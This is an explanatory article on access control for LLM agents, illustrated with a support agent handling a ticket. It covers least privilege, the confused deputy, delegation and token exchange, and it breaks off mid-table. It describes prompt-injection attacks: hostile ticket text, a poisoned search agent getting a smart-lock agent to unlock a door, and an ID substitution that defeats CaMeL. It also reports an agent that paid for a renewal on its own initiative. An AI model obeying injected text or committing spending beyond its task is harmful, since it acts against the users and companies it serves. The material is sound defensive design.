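# Access control for LLM agents: orchestrator checks, knowledge-base permissions and tool sandboxing

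## The parts of an agent and the basic ideas of access control

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. Software around the model lets it call tools, such as a mail program or a database search, returns the results and runs the model again for the next step. Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which data. It matters for agents because an agent usually acts with somebody's credentials, and can therefore open files or send messages when the person making the request isn't allowed to do so or didn't intend it. Operating-system designers developed most of the vocabulary of access control in the 1970s, for computers that many people shared.

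### From a request to an action

Ana, who works in customer support, asks her company's agent to summarise ticket 4127 and email the refund terms to the customer. The customer, who wrote the ticket, is outside the company. The agent can search the company's knowledge base, a store of documents that holds support articles alongside finance and HR files. It also has four tools (functions outside the model, which some products call plugins), one each for reading tickets, sending mail, issuing refunds and running scripts.

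The orchestrator sits between Ana and the model. It is ordinary software that holds the plan and runs the loop. It first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at this step. The context includes the company's standing instructions, Ana's request and a description of each tool. It may also include something from memory, which holds what the agent itself stored in earlier sessions, such as Ana's preference for short summaries. The model responds with more text. Because the tool descriptions specify a format, this text can be a structured call, such as the name of the ticket-reading tool with 4127 as the argument.

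The orchestrator recognises the call, runs the function, adds the ticket's text to the context and runs the model again. The model then outputs a call to search the knowledge base for refund terms, and the orchestrator adds the matching passages to the context in the same way. In the third round, the model outputs a call to the mail tool with an address and a message. When the model's output contains no further call, the orchestrator shows it to Ana as the summary, and the loop ends. In larger systems, the orchestrator may also hand part of the job to sub-agents, which run their own loops.

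The model produced text but did not open a file or send an email itself; other code acted on the text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by this loop of repeated tool calls on a user's behalf. The individual call is the natural place to check whether an action is allowed, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) builds its review of the field around it. Its definition of a tool invocation covers any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. Reads matter for access control because a search that pulls a salary file into the context has already moved the data, even if no email is sent.

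Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 such tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a widely used standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers.

### Subjects, objects and rights

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the standard way to write down who may do what: an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, which is anything that can request access, such as a person's session or a running program. (Lampson's own word was "domain".) Each column stands for an object, anything that needs protection. The cell *A*<sub>*i,j*</sub> holds the set of rights that subject *i* has over object *j*, and an empty cell means no access. For Ana's company the matrix might look like this:

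| Subject | Ticket 4127 | Support files | Finance files | HR files | Mail tool | Refund tool | Script tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ana | read, write | read | – | – | send | issue | – |
| Agent's service account | read | read | read | read | send | issue | run |
| Ana's request | read | read refund terms | – | – | send to this customer | – | – |

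The service account is the login under which the company installed the agent, and it has every right that any employee's request might need. Its row lists more rights than Ana's, and Ana's lists more than her request needs. The bottom row describes a subject that would exist only for this one job. Much of the trouble with agents comes from the differences in rights between these rows.

A matrix shows rights at a single moment, but rights change. In Lampson's rules, the owner of an object can give other subjects rights to it, and a "copy flag" on a right determines whether its holder may pass it on. Without the flag, he pointed out, nothing would stop an untested subordinate program from giving access away. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, complained that readers had kept the table and forgotten the rules, although a description of a security mechanism is incomplete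 unless it covers how access changes over time. With agents, rights change constantly. For example, the bottom row has to be created when Ana presses enter and deleted once the mail is sent.

To look up a cell, the system must also know which row to read, and it establishes this through authentication. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorization is the separate act of granting access to a principal, the entity that the system holds accountable. Principals need not match people one to one. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user who is responsible for valuable data and logs in for other work under a second principal that has no access to that data.

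People often confuse authentication with authorization, and with agents the mistake has serious consequences. A valid token shows that a request came from the company's agent, but not that sending this email to this address is part of what Ana asked for. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", meaning that its choice of a tool is an input to the authorization decision, which another component still has to make.

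### Least privilege and complete mediation

By 1975, penetration tests on many general-purpose computers had all shown that users' programs could gain unauthorized access to data. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles in the section of their paper entitled *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. They presented these more as warnings than as absolute rules. Three of the principles matter most for agents.

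Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given right. Under this rule, Ana's request should run with only the rights in the bottom row of the matrix.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. This includes access during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. If Ana loses access to a ticket at noon, an approval from ten o'clock is no longer valid. In an agent, the check has to happen after the model produces its output and before the tool call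 takes effect, at what engineers call a policy enforcement point.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies any access that nobody has explicitly granted. If the company adds a tool next month, the agent can't use it until an administrator grants access. A mistake in a list of permissions is also easier to notice, because it tends to block someone, who soon complains. If the system instead allowed everything not on a list of prohibitions, a mistake would tend to let someone through, and this might go unnoticed for a long time.

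These rules are harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions in advance, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed code for its task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track problems. The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else in the user's session, but nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. Mediation is also harder, because browser agents often work through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about clicks that separates a harmless comment from a deletion.

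### Models for granting access

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it by column or by row. Stored by column, each object has an access control list of the principals that may use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a shop clerk who checks a customer's name against a list. Stored by row, each subject holds capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the right to a particular object. Accountability is weaker with capabilities because the system checks the ticket rather than the holder's identity. However, a holder can pass on a capability with fewer rights than its own, which suits a main agent that delegates a small task to a sub-agent. Many systems use both methods, checking a list when a request first arrives and then issuing temporary capabilities for later access.

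Other models concern how an organisation decides what goes into the cells. Under role-based control, users get permissions only through roles. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a role as essentially a collection of permissions, and traces the formal model to work by Ferraiolo and Kuhn in 1992. Roles make permissions easier to administer because they stay fairly stable while staff come and go. For an agent, though, a role is too coarse, since "support assistant" covers permissions that ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

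Attribute-based control decides access using facts about the subject, the object, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let support staff read a ticket only while it is open. This is more precise than role-based control, but it depends on the facts being accurate. Surapani and colleagues warn that some facts, such as the purpose of a call, may come from the model that the rule is meant to restrain.

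Relationship-based control bases access on ties such as ownership or assignment. For example, Ana may read ticket 4127 because the case is hers. This fits how people share work, but it cannot express whether a chain of ten steps still serves the purpose someone approved.

Unlike all of these, mandatory control doesn't let the creator of a file decide who can open it, as discretionary control does. The system enforces rules that ordinary users cannot waive, usually through labels on the data. An early system called ADEPT recorded the classification of everything a program read and labeled the program's output with the highest level. If Ana's agent worked that way, an email it wrote after reading an HR file would carry the HR label, regardless of the email's content.

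Surapani and colleagues find that no single model fits agents and recommend a mixture, while conceding that the mixture could become opaque or slow.

### The confused deputy

The wrong thing can happen even when the rights in every cell of the matrix are correct. The classic case comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) calls it "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

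Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

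Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse the name SYSX, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code and some users had legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence.

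He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of the user who invoked it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and someone else leads it to use that authority on their behalf. Tymshare added a system call that let programs switch between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

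Security engineers call the underlying condition ambient authority. A program with ambient authority names an object and an operation, and the system allows the action if any of the program's rights permits it, even though the name can come from anyone. Hardy's remedy was capabilities. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that access control lists cannot provide it, because a list always keeps the name of a resource separate from the right to use it.

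### Prompt injection

Ana's request and the customer's ticket reach the model as text in the same context. Nothing in the loop forces the model to treat the request as an instruction and the ticket as material to summarise. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction, often text inside a retrieved document or a tool result. A customer who guesses that an agent will read the ticket can include a passage meant for the agent. The model's next output may then be a call that Ana never asked for, such as a refund or an email that sends a finance file to a stranger.

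If the orchestrator does no checking of its own, it runs that call with the service account's credential. The mail server authenticates the account, confirms that the account may send mail, and sends the message. The customer has only one right in the matrix, but has acted through the account that has the most. The Tymshare accident happened the same way, with a file name in place of the ticket.

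The agent's case differs from the compiler's in ways that make it worse. A compiler behaves the same way each time, while the model's choice is probabilistic and depends on everything in its context. Authority may also pass through several components. Surapani and colleagues sketch a case in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator delegates the task to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it cannot detect that an outsider's message led to the request. The attack can also enter in more places, since an attacker can use any sentence of any document the agent will read, whereas Hardy's user had to use a field meant for a file name.

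Agents would lose much of their usefulness if they ignored every instruction in outside text. For example, an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is outside text that changes its behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues use their GitLab example again, this time with a user who wants a summary of issue 745. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, and the user is probably glad. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changed the task. Web browsers face a similar problem with scripts from other sites, and handle it by checking each script's source and confining what it can do. Agents mostly have poor information about the source of an instruction, and what confinement they have at this level depends on the model's own training.

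Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank some instructions above others reduces the number of unauthorised calls the models propose. But Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate guard gets wrong, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule. Both groups want firm checks outside the model.

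The protection such a check provides depends on which row of the matrix it enforces. If the company limited the agent to Ana's own rights, the agent would lose access to the finance files, the HR files and the script tool. It would keep the refund tool and could still send mail to any address, because Ana has both rights. The bottom row removes the refund tool and fixes the mail's recipient, but it doesn't restrict the wording, which the model still composes with the customer's ticket in its context.

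## Mapping an agent's interaction points and trust boundaries

To enforce the bottom row of the matrix, Ana's company has to know where to put the checks, so it needs a list of every point where data or a request passes from one part of the system to another. Some of these points are trust boundaries, where the company trusts one side less than the other. The ticket tool's reply crosses one, because someone outside the company wrote the text in it. An engineer making the list will easily remember calls with a visible effect, such as sending mail, but can easily forget that old notes also enter the context from memory. A formal model makes omissions less likely, because the engineer can go through its kinds of interaction one at a time.

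### Five kinds of action and five routes of attack

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) model an agent's interactions before designing SEAgent, a defence that tracks how information moves between agents and tools. The model's four sets are the agents, the tools, the users and the databases that agents retrieve documents from. Five kinds of action connect these sets, three carrying input to an agent and two carrying output from it.

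| Action | Notation | In Ana's case | Route of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User *u* sends query *q* to agent *a* | (*u*, *q*, *a*) | Ana's request | A malicious user types the instruction (direct prompt injection) |
| Tool *t* returns a result | (*t*, *a*, *res*) | The text of ticket 4127 | The result contains an instruction (indirect prompt injection) |
| Database *d* returns documents | (*d*, *a*, *ret*) | The refund terms | Someone plants an instruction in a stored document (retrieval poisoning) |
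| Agent *a*<sub>1</sub> sends a message to agent *a*<sub>2</sub> | (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *msg*) | A sub-agent receives the job of writing the email | One agent gets another to misuse its rights (confused deputy) |
| Agent *a* calls tool *t* | (*a*, *t*, *args*) | The call to the mail tool | An agent from an unverified supplier makes a call of its own |

In this model, each agent is a function that takes its context and the actions that have just arrived, and returns a set of outgoing actions and a natural-language reply. A round is the whole loop for one request and ends when no agent produces another outgoing action.

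Ji and colleagues identify the five routes of attack by working out how an attacker could control each kind of action. They assume the attacker knows the system's design and tools but can't change the model's weights or alter an action while it runs.

Messages between agents are the least obvious attack route. This attack has been demonstrated on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that broadcasts each agent's messages to all the others. A user installs a web-search agent that contains a hidden instruction to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it broadcasts the request, and the smart-lock agent unlocks the door. An attacker can do the same through a benign search agent by planting the instruction in content that the agent retrieves.

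The model is incomplete as a checklist. It places memory inside the agent, so recalling a note from an earlier session is not a separate action. It assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, whereas Surapani and colleagues include a tool provider who misdescribes a tool among their possible attackers. It represents database retrieval only as incoming data, so there is no outgoing request for a policy to refuse. It also doesn't treat the agent's reply to the user as an outgoing action, so a salary figure in Ana's summary would not count as a violation. The map for Ana's request needs entries to cover all four gaps.

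### Actions outside the minimal set

Ji and colleagues use the model to define privilege escalation. For a query *q*, let *T<sub>q</sub>* be the smallest set of outgoing actions that resolves it. An agent escalates its privileges if, at any step of the round, it produces an outgoing action outside *T<sub>q</sub>*. The arguments count as part of the action, so an email to the wrong address is outside *T<sub>q</sub>* even though Ana's request needs an email.

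In an operating system, privilege escalation usually means that a user gains rights they did not have before. Ji and colleagues' definition applies least privilege to each action, so an agent can escalate while using only rights it already has. The company's service account is allowed to issue refunds, but a refund would still be an escalation here because Ana didn't ask for one.

Nobody can apply this test directly, because nobody has *T<sub>q</sub>*. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined" and accept that it is often unknown in advance. When Ana presses enter, the company can predict that the agent will read ticket 4127, look up the refund terms and send one email. But it can't specify the recipient until the customer's address is looked up, or the body until the agent has found the terms. By then the context also contains the customer's text, which may influence how the model fills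 in the missing arguments.

Some requests have no single smallest set. If the refund terms appear in two support articles, the agent needs only one of them, and either will do. The definition also counts harmless extra access as privilege escalation, as when the browser agent summarised a second, linked GitLab issue. A usable policy therefore has to allow more than *T<sub>q</sub>*, and an attacker can try to keep an attack within that extra access.

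Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes a case with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. The payment is outside *T<sub>q</sub>*, so the definition covers this case even though the threat model does not. A company that placed checks only where hostile text can enter would miss mistakes like this one.

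### Who delegated authority, and where content came from

The five kinds of action describe what passes between the parts of the system, but they don't establish whose authority is behind it. For that, Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers:

- Layer 0 is the human user, or the person whose data the task concerns. All legitimate authority starts here.
- Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, sets its policies and supplies its credentials.
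- Layer 2 is the main agent, which interprets the task and chooses the tools.
- Layer 3 consists of any sub-agents.
- Layer 4 consists of the tool endpoints, such as the mail server and the ticket database.

Ana's permissions and her company's policy limit each other. Ana can ask for something that the policy forbids, and the company can install a tool that she has no right to use. Each layer below them should pass on no more authority than it received. The layers show the order of authority, but a task does not have to go through them in sequence. It may skip the sub-agents, branch out to several of them or pass between agents at the same level.

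Surapani and colleagues keep this delegation graph separate from a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. For Ana's request, the delegation graph runs from Ana and the company to the agent and on to the mail tool. The provenance graph runs from the customer to the ticket, then into the agent's context and out in the email. The customer has a path to the mail tool in the provenance graph but not in the delegation graph. Prompt injection occurs when content that reaches the agent through a provenance path directs its actions as though the content's source had been delegated authority.

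Tool endpoints appear in both graphs. The agent needs permission to use the ticket database, which also returns text that outsiders wrote. If an engineer draws only one graph, the arrow from the database back to the agent looks like all the others, and the engineer can easily assume that an approved tool returns approved instructions.

A check on the email needs both graphs. The delegation graph shows that Ana may send mail, so a check that used it alone would allow an email to a stranger whose address came from the ticket's text. A check that used only the provenance graph might block a reply that Ana asked the agent to send to an outsider, because the email depends on that outsider's words.

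Surapani and colleagues put the facts for such a decision into one record: the chain of principals, the operation, the endpoint, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the provenance. They offer the record as a shared vocabulary, not a formal theory. It has a practical advantage over *T<sub>q</sub>* because the system can collect these facts by the moment of the call, without predicting the whole task.

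### Six places for a check

Surapani and colleagues identify at least six places for a policy enforcement point. The table applies them to the email in Ana's request.

| Place | Information available there | What a check there can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | A call to a tool that the task doesn't need | Calls that take another path to the tool |
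| In the orchestrator | Ana's request, earlier steps and messages to sub-agents | An email that uses an address from the ticket's text | Calls made outside this framework |
| In a wrapper around the mail tool | The recipient and the body | An email to an address that the rules don't allow | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At the tool server or gateway | The endpoint, the object and the claims in the credential | Use of a mailbox that the credential doesn't cover | A permitted email sent for the wrong reason |
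| In a sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | A script that connects to an unapproved address | Misuse of an application the sandbox allows |
| In the mail service | The operation and usually only the account that requests it | Any email that breaks the service's own rules, whatever its route | An email that the account may send but Ana didn't want |

They conclude from these that a check nearer the model generally has more information about the task than one nearer the resource, but is easier to bypass and less able to enforce a refusal.

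The table fits this rule only roughly. The guard beside the model is the nearest of the six, but it has less information than the orchestrator unless another component supplies the task's history. A sandbox tightly controls the machine's resources but has no information about customers or tickets.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the rule with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. The assistant proposes a lookup in the HR system and then an email. A guard beside the model could block the email, but it has no record that the address came from the invitation. A wrapper could refuse outside addresses, but it could not distinguish this email from one the user had requested. The gateway would receive a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to either block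 all outside mail or allow this message. Only the orchestrator could refuse the email because the address came from the invitation. If a call bypassed the orchestrator, only the mail service could refuse it.

No experiment supports this argument, and its case is easier than Ana's. The calendar user never asked for an email, so the system can refuse to send any. Ana asked for an email to an outsider, so a check has to distinguish the right email from a wrong one.

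Experiments by Ji and colleagues only partly support the rule. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, to test IsolateGPT, an existing defence that runs each tool in its own compartment under its own language model. A central planner, also a language model, decides which tools the task needs, and the system treats a call outside the plan as a possible attack. No attacks succeeded when the hostile text was in a tool's result. When it was in documents that the planner retrieved, between 43% and 55% succeeded, depending on the kind of harm, compared with 50% to 80% for an agent with no defence. The defence made almost no difference to attacks aimed at financial harm, of which 51% succeeded with it and 50% without it.

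Comparing calls with the plan could not help here, because the planner's information about the task included the attacker's text, which had shaped the plan. More information improves a check only if the check also has a reliable record of where each part came from.

Ji and colleagues also sent the poisoned documents to the compartments instead of the planner, and 3% to 6% of the attacks succeeded. IsolateGPT handled intermediate steps in unnamed compartments that lacked detailed permission checks, so some calls escaped control. Surapani and colleagues expect this kind of bypass near the model. However, the experiment changed only where the hostile text was sent, while the check stayed in the same place. Neither group has tested the same rule in all six places.

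Ji and colleagues also attacked CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the order of the tool calls from the user's request alone and a second model only processes text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added text containing a different ID to that message. CaMeL made the right calls in the right order but gave the attacker access. Ji and colleagues report no success rate for this attack, but it shows that a correct sequence of calls is not enough when an argument comes from outside. A check at the lock might not have helped either, since the lock would have received a valid request from the owner to admit a guest. The check would have needed independent information, such as a list of the family's IDs, to refuse the request.

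OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, the payment system should enforce spending limits, and the code repository should block unsafe changes. OpenAI also acknowledges that no single layer can determine that an action is safe. In the guide's invoice example, the renewal could have passed any spending limit. Similarly, the mail server at Ana's company can refuse a forbidden address but can't determine which customer Ana meant. The orchestrator can match the recipient to ticket 4127, and the mail server can then refuse any message without proof of the orchestrator's approval, such as a signed token.

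### The map for Ana's request

The company can now list every interaction in the request and the data passed in each one. The authority column shows whose rights each step should use, which may be narrower than those of the service account that runs it.

| Interaction | Data crossing | Authority used | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to agent | Her request | Ana's login | Authenticate Ana and limit the task to ticket 4127, the refund terms and one email |
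| Company to agent | Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The company's, as operator | Confirm that each description matches the version the company approved |
| Memory to agent | Ana's preference for short summaries | Ana's right to her own entries | Exclude other people's entries and keep the source of each note |
| Agent to ticket tool | The number 4127 | Ana's right to read the ticket | Confirm that she still has the right and that the number matches her request |
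| Ticket tool to agent | The customer's message and address | None, since a result grants no authority | Label the message as an outsider's text |
| Agent to knowledge base | Search terms | Ana's right to read the refund terms | Limit the search to documents that she may read for this task |
| Knowledge base to agent | Matching passages | None | Check the permission on each passage and keep its source |
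| Agent to sub-agent, if there is one | Part of the task and its context | A narrower part of Ana's authority | Pass on the limits and only the data that the sub-agent needs |
| Agent to mail tool | Recipient, subject and body | Ana's right to send, for this customer only | Compare the recipient with the customer's record and check the sources of the body |
| Mail service to customer | The finished email | The company's mail account | Refuse a message without an approval for this task |
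| Agent to Ana | The summary | Ana's right to read the contents | Remove anything that she may not read |
| Agent to memory | Anything it stores for later | Ana's right to add to her own entries | Keep the outsider label on text from the ticket |

The refund and script tools have no row, so under fail-safe defaults the agent can't call them for this request.

The ticket tool has two rows because it is in both graphs. The check on the call is whether Ana may access the ticket, and the check on the reply is how far to trust its text. One label for the whole reply would be too coarse. Suppose the company confirmed the customer's address when the customer opened an account. The agent needs to use that address and ignore any other address in the customer's message, so the tool should return the confirmed address and the message as separate fields with separate labels.

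OpenAI suggests testing such a map by starting from an input that deserves little trust, following it to a serious effect and identifying the independent boundary that limits that effect. In Ana's case, the path leads from the customer's message to the email, and the boundary is the check on the recipient and the body. The guide's example is a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Having a person approve each message limits what the agent can send, but it doesn't undo a read of a sensitive record or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. The search terms in Ana's map are a possible path of this kind. If an outside vendor runs the search service, a query that contains the customer's details discloses them before anyone reviews the email.

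The guide also asks what worst outcome an agent can complete before another independent decision. If the checks in the table work, that outcome is probably a badly worded or misleading email to the right customer.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Ana's map covers one agent and at most one helper. If the company divides the work among several agents, each with its own permissions, a reviewer can approve every permission separately and miss what they allow together. OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities in combination, because access to sensitive data and the ability to send external email together make it possible to disclose that data. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for doing this at design time.

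In this method two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can send each other messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because even a sub-agent that only takes orders can return text with an injected instruction in it. A meeting counts only if the agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. Parisel measures the distance between two actions, which he calls the blast radius, as

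*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit of the organisation that contains both resources, counting the whole company as depth 0. *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive resource. Resources in different top-level divisions are therefore 0.5 apart before the multiplier, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

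Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if they meet and the largest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold *θ*. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. Parisel deliberately assumes the worst case here and doesn't claim that the first agent could actually command the others.

A design satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. The actions in any one agent's effective autonomy must stay within a second distance limit. The company must have explicitly allowed every arrow. Finally, no two agents may form a combination that Parisel calls collusion, although it needs no intent on their part. He defines three such combinations:

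- An agent approves access for another agent that it can also influence.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- An agent can influence another, and their effective autonomy reaches into two areas that policy requires to stay apart.

Parisel applies the method to an invented company with ten agents, a threshold of about 0.22 and an individual limit of 0.5. In one pair, the agent that needs approval for a release also writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. Both agents are within the individual limit, so a review of each agent's reach on its own would pass them. The analysis flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision.

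This single synthetic example shows that the calculation works, but not how often its warnings would be right in a real company. The method also depends on accurate lists of resources, approvals and permitted channels, and the company has to repeat the analysis when permissions or workflows change. The method does not represent time or the order of actions. It assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it, because both actions concern the same resource.

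The definitions also leave a gap that would affect Ana's company. Suppose one agent reads tickets and writes case notes, while a second reads only those notes and issues refunds. Support and Finance are separate top-level divisions, and refunds have a multiplier of 1.75. If the agents can message each other, the analysis compares all their actions. The distance between the notes and the refunds is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, well above Parisel's threshold, so the analysis links the agents.

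If the ticket agent and the refund agent communicate only through the notes, however, the analysis compares what the ticket agent can write with what the refund agent can read. Both are the same notes, so the distance is zero and no arrow appears at any threshold above zero. A customer's instruction could still pass from the ticket into a note and lead to a refund. In Parisel's example, the arrow to the approving agent appears only because that agent also reads a deployment policy in another division. Its power to approve doesn't add to the distance. The company could detect such paths by treating the shared notes as a message channel, or by counting what the receiving agent can write as well as what it can read.

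## Whose authority the agent acts with

In the map for Ana's request, the agent sends the email under Ana's right to send mail, limited to one customer. The mail server can apply that limit only if the call includes a record of the user, the agent and the job. Whether the call includes that record depends on the login the company gave the agent.

### A borrowed login, a shared account or a separate identity

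The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use Ana's login. She signs in, and the orchestrator reuses her session for every call. The agent then has exactly Ana's rights, so it can't open the finance files but can still issue refunds. The mail server logs a message as Ana's whether she or the model wrote it, so an investigator can't tell which of them did. OpenAI advises companies to keep an agent's identity separate from any employee's, even when the agent works closely with one person.

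With a shared service account, every employee's request runs under the same login. Ana has no right to read the finance files, but the account does, so she can get them by asking the agent, without any prompt injection. The finance system authenticates the account and returns the files, so even the least privileged employee has the account's full access. The company could have the orchestrator check Ana's rights first, but no second check would catch a call that got past it. The log shows only the service account, so nobody can trace the request to Ana unless the orchestrator kept a matching record. Such accounts often use a static API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the service that receives the key can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

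In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and acts on Ana's behalf, so each call carries both names. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, describes how to do this with existing standards. It requires the service that receives a call to use both names when deciding whether to allow it. The finance system can then refuse a call because Ana lacks the right, even though the agent has it, and the log shows both who asked and which agent acted. A service that reads only the agent's name loses this protection, and the agent becomes a shared account again.

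### Computing the effective rights

Two names still leave the agent with more access than the job needs. The full rule takes the rights that appear in all three of the following sets:

*E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

*U* is what the user may do, *G* is what the company has granted the agent, and *T* is what the task requires. Cloudflare, a network and cloud company, proposed the rule in this form. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock computes the intersection of the three when a task starts, then applies any further limits set by the data's owner.

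If the agent keeps the grants of the old service account, the sets for Ana's request are:

- *U* = {read ticket 4127, write to ticket 4127, read support files, send mail, issue refunds}
- *G* = {read ticket 4127, read support files, read finance files, read HR files, send mail, issue refunds, run scripts}
- *T* = {read ticket 4127, read the refund terms, send mail to this customer}

A broad right includes every specific right under it, so "send mail" includes "send mail to this customer". The first two sets have four rights in common:

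*U* ∩ *G* = {read ticket 4127, read support files, send mail, issue refunds}

Finance files, HR files and scripts drop out because Ana has no right to them. Writing to the ticket drops out because the agent has no such grant. Adding the task leaves:

*E* = {read ticket 4127, read the refund terms, send mail to this customer}

Here *E* equals *T*, because Ana and the agent both have every permission the task needs. *U* and *G* restrict *E* only when a task needs a permission that Ana or the agent lacks. If Ana asked for a summary of the finance files, the system would refuse, because reading them would be in *T* and *G* but not in *U*. If she asked the agent to add a note to the ticket, the system would refuse because that action is not in *G*.

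A job that starts on a schedule has no user like Ana requesting it. Silverlock runs it under the standing authority of a person or system that approved it in advance. Kasselman and colleagues also allow an agent to obtain access purely on its own behalf. In that case, only *G* and *T* limit the job, so the company has to choose the agent's grants more carefully.

### Passing authority down a chain

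When the agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive no right that the agent didn't have. If *S*<sub>0</sub> is the set *E* and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the scope after *i* handovers, the rule is:

*S*<sub>*i*+1</sub> ⊆ *S<sub>i</sub>*

For example, a sub-agent that writes the email might get permission to read the refund terms and to send mail to this customer, and its call to the mail tool might carry only the second permission. Neither the sub-agent nor the mail tool could then access the ticket.

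Limits stated only in words tend to get lost, as the read-only limit did when the orchestrator handed the invoice task to a finance sub-agent. One remedy is to put the limit in the credential. Macaroons are tokens that let any holder add a restriction, such as a recipient, an expiry time or a maximum number of uses, but let nobody remove one. The orchestrator could add "this customer only" before passing the token on.

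This works only if the mail tool interprets and enforces the restriction. The subset rule also doesn't limit repetition, so a sub-agent allowed to email the customer could do so a thousand times unless the token caps the number of emails. Surapani and colleagues review newer designs that bind a token to each call and keep evidence of every handover. They regard the agreement among these designs as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus.

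### Carrying the limits in OAuth tokens

Most business software already uses OAuth, a standard by which a user gives a program limited access without giving it a password. An authorization server checks the request and issues an access token, which the program presents to the service it wants to use. RFC 8693, the token-exchange standard, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step. For Ana's email, the sequence could run as follows:

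1. Ana signs in to the company's authorization server in her browser and approves the access that the agent requests. The server returns a one-time code to the agent's software.
2. The software proves its own identity to the server and redeems the code for an access token that names Ana as the user and the agent as the client.
3. Before it calls the mail tool, the software sends this token back to the server with a second token that identifies the agent as the acting party. It asks for a new token that works only at the mail tool and only for sending.
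4. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues the new one.
5. The mail tool checks the new token's issuer, expiry time and intended recipient, then decides whether to allow the call.

Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary OAuth, and the exchange itself is in steps 3 and 4. The new token might contain these fields, which OAuth calls claims:

| Claim | Content for Ana's email |
|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Ana |
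| act (actor) | The support agent |
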